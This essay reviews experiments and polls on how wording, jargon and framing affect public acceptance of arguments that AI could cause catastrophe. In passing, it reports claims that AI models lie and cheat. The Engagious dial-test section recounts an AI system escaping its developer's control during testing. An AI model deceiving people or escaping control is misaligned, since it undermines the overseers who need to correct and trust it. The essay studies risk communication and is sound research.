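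A further objection is that simple essays can keep the author's assumptions. Linch (2026), a blogger who has helped to fund AI safety research, complained that introductions to the subject use too much insider language, including rationalist jargon, and wrote *The simplest case for AI catastrophe* as an alternative. In a LessWrong discussion of what would count as simplest, one commenter pointed to a shorter essay, *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk*, and wished that somebody would rewrite it without its "in-group jargon and tacit assumptions". The shorter essay argues that anyone who thinks nuclear or biological weapons could end humanity should think the same of advanced AI, which would produce more such things faster. This assumes the reader already believes that nuclear weapons could end humanity. The essay also uses phrases such as "differentially defensive technology", meaning technology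 that helps defenders more than attackers.

An argument can still rest on an unstated assumption after its jargon is removed. The pitch in *KISS AI Safety* says in plain words that companies are building machines smarter than us, that nobody understands them, and that they lie and cheat. It then concludes that if this continues we will lose control or die, without explaining how lying leads to death. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a similar complaint. The reviewer thinks the book relies on the unstated premise that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligent AI without long-term goals of its own. The reviewer doesn't call the premise wrong, but wanted the book to state and defend it.

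This objection is a reason to state the assumptions, but not to keep the jargon. Plain words make a missing step easier to see, as in the *KISS AI Safety* pitch. They also help opponents. One LessWrong reader who was writing a refutation of the AI catastrophe argument had struggled to find a cogent version, and said that Linch's had flaws but was "substantial enough to argue against". However, stating the assumptions takes space. Linch planned 1,000 to 1,200 words, wrote about 2,500, and still admits that the language is "far from no jargon".

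## What have tests of AI risk messages found about wording?

No published experiment seems to have compared the AI catastrophe argument in rationalist vocabulary with the same argument in plain words. Researchers have tested many other messages about AI risk, but they mostly changed the subject, the messenger or the story, and the wording changed too. The closest experiment changed only the words, describing AI in either human-like or neutral terms. This had little or no effect on what readers thought of AI.

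### Describing AI in human terms

Some critics object when writers say that an AI system "thinks" or "decides", because such words may lead readers to misjudge what it can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this concern on 815 Americans. Each participant read three articles, seven or eight pages in all, that the researchers adapted from news stories, press releases and white papers.

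Two of the packets explained large language models, and two explained recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to buy or watch. For each technology, one packet described it in human-like terms and the other in neutral terms. One human-like passage said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The neutral version referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them".

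Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers used Bayes factors to compare how much the answers changed in each group. A Bayes factor of 5 for "no effect" means that the data were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did.

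With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The evidence from the language-model packets alone was weaker. It favoured no effect on seven measures and weakly favoured an effect on one, about whether AI will match human teachers. It was inconclusive on the measure closest to the AI catastrophe argument, which was about losing control.

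Hou and colleagues also left out anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. This is a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it would also remove people who couldn't follow a text because of its wording, which would hide the kind of effect jargon might have. Of the roughly 200 people who read each language-model packet, 25 failed the comprehension test after the human-like version and 38 after the neutral one. The difference could be chance (a rough calculation gives p = .07), but it suggests that the two versions may not have been equally easy to follow.

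A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of unedited extracts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. One passage warned that AI may soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The researchers included this packet to check that a single sitting could change people's minds, and it did. Readers came to see AI's effect on society less favourably, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for a change. They also became less confident in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37, but this evidence is weaker than the figure suggests because participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading. The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was again inconclusive.

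Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. This is plausible, but their comparison was uneven because the Doomsday packet differed from the others in subject, stance and wording, while the paired packets differed from each other only in scattered phrases. The paired packets were also neutral explainers, so they contained no argument that wording could strengthen or weaken.

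By contrast, the older paper *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) found that the name given to an automated decision-making system can change how people judge it. In the second of its two experiments, the researchers took short stories from an earlier study, changed only the name for the system, and asked people how fair and trustworthy it was. Perhaps a name matters more when people judge one particular decision than when they give their general opinion of AI, which many have already formed.

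Neither paper is about jargon. Words such as "think" are familiar to everyone, and some of the neutral replacements, such as "complex sets of algorithms" for "smart engines", are slightly more technical. Hou and colleagues show that changing the words in a long text does not always change readers' opinions, at least after one reading, but their changes did not make the text much harder to read.

### Jobs, children and extinction

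In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They used three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. On average, a respondent saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. They came last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

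Trippenbach and colleagues varied the messages' subject and persuasive tactic, such as telling a story or pointing to a consensus. They kept the messages similar in length but did not vary technical vocabulary separately. If one of the existential risk messages sounded more abstract or technical than the messages about jobs, the effect of that wording can't be separated from the effect of the subject.

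Each theme had only three messages, so a single unappealing sentence could noticeably change a theme's score. In the mental health theme, a message about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real did badly enough to lower the average. Without it, people picked the theme's messages as best and worst about equally often. The existential risk messages could have had the same problem, but they did poorly with so many groups that one unappealing sentence is a less likely explanation.

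The ranking also doesn't show whether the messages changed anyone's mind. People had to choose between messages, so one had to come last even if all 18 worried them. Poll results suggest that people can believe in the danger without acting on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Voters who think extinction is likely but don't prioritize AI already understand the claim.

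Existential risk messages have done better in experiments that measured concern, so a message that comes last in a contest can still have the effect its writer wanted. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) covers three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and UK, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in these experiments, reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms.

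Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the low ranking arises because people avoid reminders of their own death and defend themselves against messages that contain them. They give "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, as an example of a message that most people are likely to dismiss. If this is right, plain words could make the AI catastrophe argument less persuasive, because "it could kill everyone" is a much clearer reminder of death than "existential catastrophe". But they took the theory from research on other subjects, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

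### Showing people the argument

AI Impacts, which also surveys AI researchers, polled the American public on arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the four polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the largest. It calls the project "small and scrappy", and nobody checked the analysis carefully.

Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. Ten of the arguments came from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list the group published in August 2024. The eleventh was a control, introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its text was only about how AI might contribute a lot to making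 music.

The first poll included counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change, though the writers wanted estimates to rise. When the group removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly. In the largest poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If all 500 people are in those figures, about 100 raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 17.

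The ratings of how compelling the arguments were seem even less informative. Every argument averaged between 2 and 3, and the music argument ranked third highest, though it was third lowest at raising people's estimates. A researcher who used these ratings to compare a jargon version with a plain one could easily mistake noise for an effect of wording.

The average estimate before reading was 24% and the median was 11%. People gave substantially lower probabilities when they chose from buttons showing ranges than when they used a slider or typed a number, so they probably didn't have a settled number in mind.

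The ranking of the arguments is only weak evidence that vocabulary had an effect. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand. Arguments about dangerous new agents ranked lower, including one that used the insider phrase "competent non-aligned agents", although its text explains that agents are systems that "autonomously pursue goals". The phrase may have put readers off, or they may find it easier to believe in careless people than in machines that scheme. Each argument had only about 45 readers, so the order could also be partly luck. The poll asked people whether they understood the argument, which is the obvious place to look for an effect of vocabulary, but AI Impacts published the raw data without reporting the answers to that question.

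*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physicist and educator at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

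| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Confidence in that estimate (1–5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change. The median moved by a whole range, but people could only choose from seven ranges, so the shift in the mean, about six points, is a better guide to the size of the effect. The question also asked people to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, which probably raised the estimates both before and after.

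These figures are weak evidence of how the general public would respond. People chose to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and 93% already thought that AI risk should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement. Only half the audience answered both surveys, and people who disliked the talk may have skipped the second. There was no control group, so the researchers can't tell how much estimates would have changed if people had heard a different talk or just answered twice. Some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, even though the survey was anonymous. The speaker had co-written the book and was one of the two people who designed the survey and wrote up its results.

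Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. If unfamiliar words were a serious obstacle, newcomers should have moved least, so the speakers' wording can't have completely kept them from following the argument. But an audience can ask a speaker what a term means, and these newcomers had chosen to spend an evening hearing the argument. A casual reader who meets "orthogonality thesis" in an article will probably stop reading.

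### Warnings from experts and stories about real events

In the largest AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. A commenter on the poll said the argument told readers that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, and suspected that people moved towards the 5%, which was lower than many had started with. The rewritten argument in the previous section could have the same problem, since a reader who already puts the risk at 20% may find it reassuring that many researchers put it above 10%. The word "credence", a philosopher's term for how strongly someone believes something, may also have weakened the original argument.

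Field also tested an expert's warning, but on people who work in AI. Each of the 111 people in the survey was randomly assigned one of four passages: a summary of worries about alignment by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; a well-known warning about other technologies by Bill Joy; an alarming near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; or a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Readers liked Russell's passage best, but the passages' effects on opinions did not detectably differ. Only 87 people, about 22 per passage, reached the final questions, so the survey could have missed any difference that wasn't large.

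One of Field's expert respondents objected to a claim about "OOM-level improvements in X-years", where OOM stands for orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The respondent understood the abbreviation but thought the extrapolation was nonsense, so plainer wording would not have removed the objection.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) compared warnings by company heads with an account of a real event. Engagious, a US message-testing firm, had people turn a dial while they listened to show how they felt from moment to moment. It held two rounds of tests, in late July and mid-August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

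In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with a simple account of a recent incident in which an AI system had escaped its developer's control during testing. Engagious reports that this had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped seeing future risks as implausible scaremongering. Most people had not heard of the incident.

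That is useful evidence about what to talk about, but weak evidence about wording. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or the size of the effect, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it replaced a claim that AI is making people dumber with an argument that AI is dehumanising. It described its account of the incident as easy to understand, but didn't test a technical account of the same incident, which people might have reacted to just as strongly.

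The second script also admitted that the risks sound like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The message still persuaded them. This gives some support to the advice in *KISS AI Safety* to use the comparison with films rather than avoid it, though the real incident may have persuaded people despite the films.

A larger experiment confirms that stories help, at least for smaller-scale harms. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people from the US, UK and Australia read a short story about one AI risk, such as deepfakes or harmful chatbots. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Both versions made people more concerned, but the single-victim version had a larger effect and readers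 found it more vivid. The most compelling story was about a future victim of a nerve agent designed with AI.

The researchers controlled the length and tone of the stories, so this is better evidence than the dial tests. But a story about one victim contains different facts from a set of statistics, so the two versions differed in more than their wording. The advice to be vivid would still tend to lead writers to use plain language, because readers can picture a man choking on a nerve agent but not instrumental convergence. One commenter doubted that the result applies to an AI takeover, because very specific takeover scenarios seem to backfire, but this was the commenter's impression and the study did not test it.

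Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed nearly 6,200 US voters statements about AI without naming the speakers. Nationally, 60% agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 32% agreed with one by the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. The Pope's formal language evidently didn't put many people off. But the statements made different claims, so the study compared opinions more than styles, and none of the statements was about extinction.

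### The text that named instrumental convergence

In early 2025, Noah Wilson ran a small pilot study in which 100 Americans each read one of four explanations of why AI might be dangerous. One of the four used some of the vocabulary in question. The first 20 participants were friends and family, and the other 80 came from an online panel. After reading, they reported how much the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation of AI.

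One text listed expert warnings, another used an analogy for superintelligence, and a third told a story about people gradually losing control. The fourth explained that AI systems take their goals literally and may pursue "convergent instrumental goals", and it also used the terms "rational agent" and "utility function". It defined instrumental goals with the example that people want money because it helps with almost any other goal.

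On Wilson's scoring of the answers, the story had the largest average effect (1.88 for concern and 2.04 for support for regulation) and that fourth text had the smallest (1.24 and 1.60). We would expect this pattern if jargon weakened the argument. But with about 25 people per text, the differences could easily be chance (p = .18 for concern and .40 for regulation). The texts also differed in many other ways, including whether they told a story.

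About 80% of Wilson's participants said they had become more concerned, but this figure is hard to interpret. They judged their own change after reading, whereas respondents in the AI Impacts polls answered the same question before and after. None of Wilson's participants read an unrelated text for comparison. When asked right after reading a warning whether it worried them, people may say yes to be agreeable.

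Wilson had more success with the same idea in conversation. When friends asked why a machine without desires would turn dangerous, a short explanation of convergent instrumental goals was often effective. Unlike the strangers who read a text for a survey, the friends had asked the question that the idea answers, so they had a use for the explanation, much like the hospital participants who read pop-up definitions to answer questions.

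Most advice on wording has not been tested this way. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* warns people who explain AI risk against just shortening and simplifying existing arguments, such as Yudkowsky's. The author acknowledges that they haven't rigorously tested different versions on readers. The advice may well be right, but it rests on instinct and conversations with people outside the rationalist community.

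The tests also mostly didn't measure the outcomes on which jargon has had its clearest effects. Hou and colleagues, AI Impacts, Wilson, and Kestin and Soares asked what people thought about AI, but not how easy the text felt to read or whether the writer seemed honest and well-meaning. Rationalist vocabulary could have worsened all of these impressions without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

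The tests give a rough idea of how much wording could change opinions about the risk itself. Reading an argument raised the average estimate by 1.3 points in the largest AI Impacts poll, and an hour of talk and discussion raised it by about six points at Harvard. The difference in effect between two understandable versions of an argument is probably smaller than the effect of hearing the argument at all, so it would be hard to detect. The difference could be as large as the whole effect if one version has so much jargon that readers never work out what it claims.
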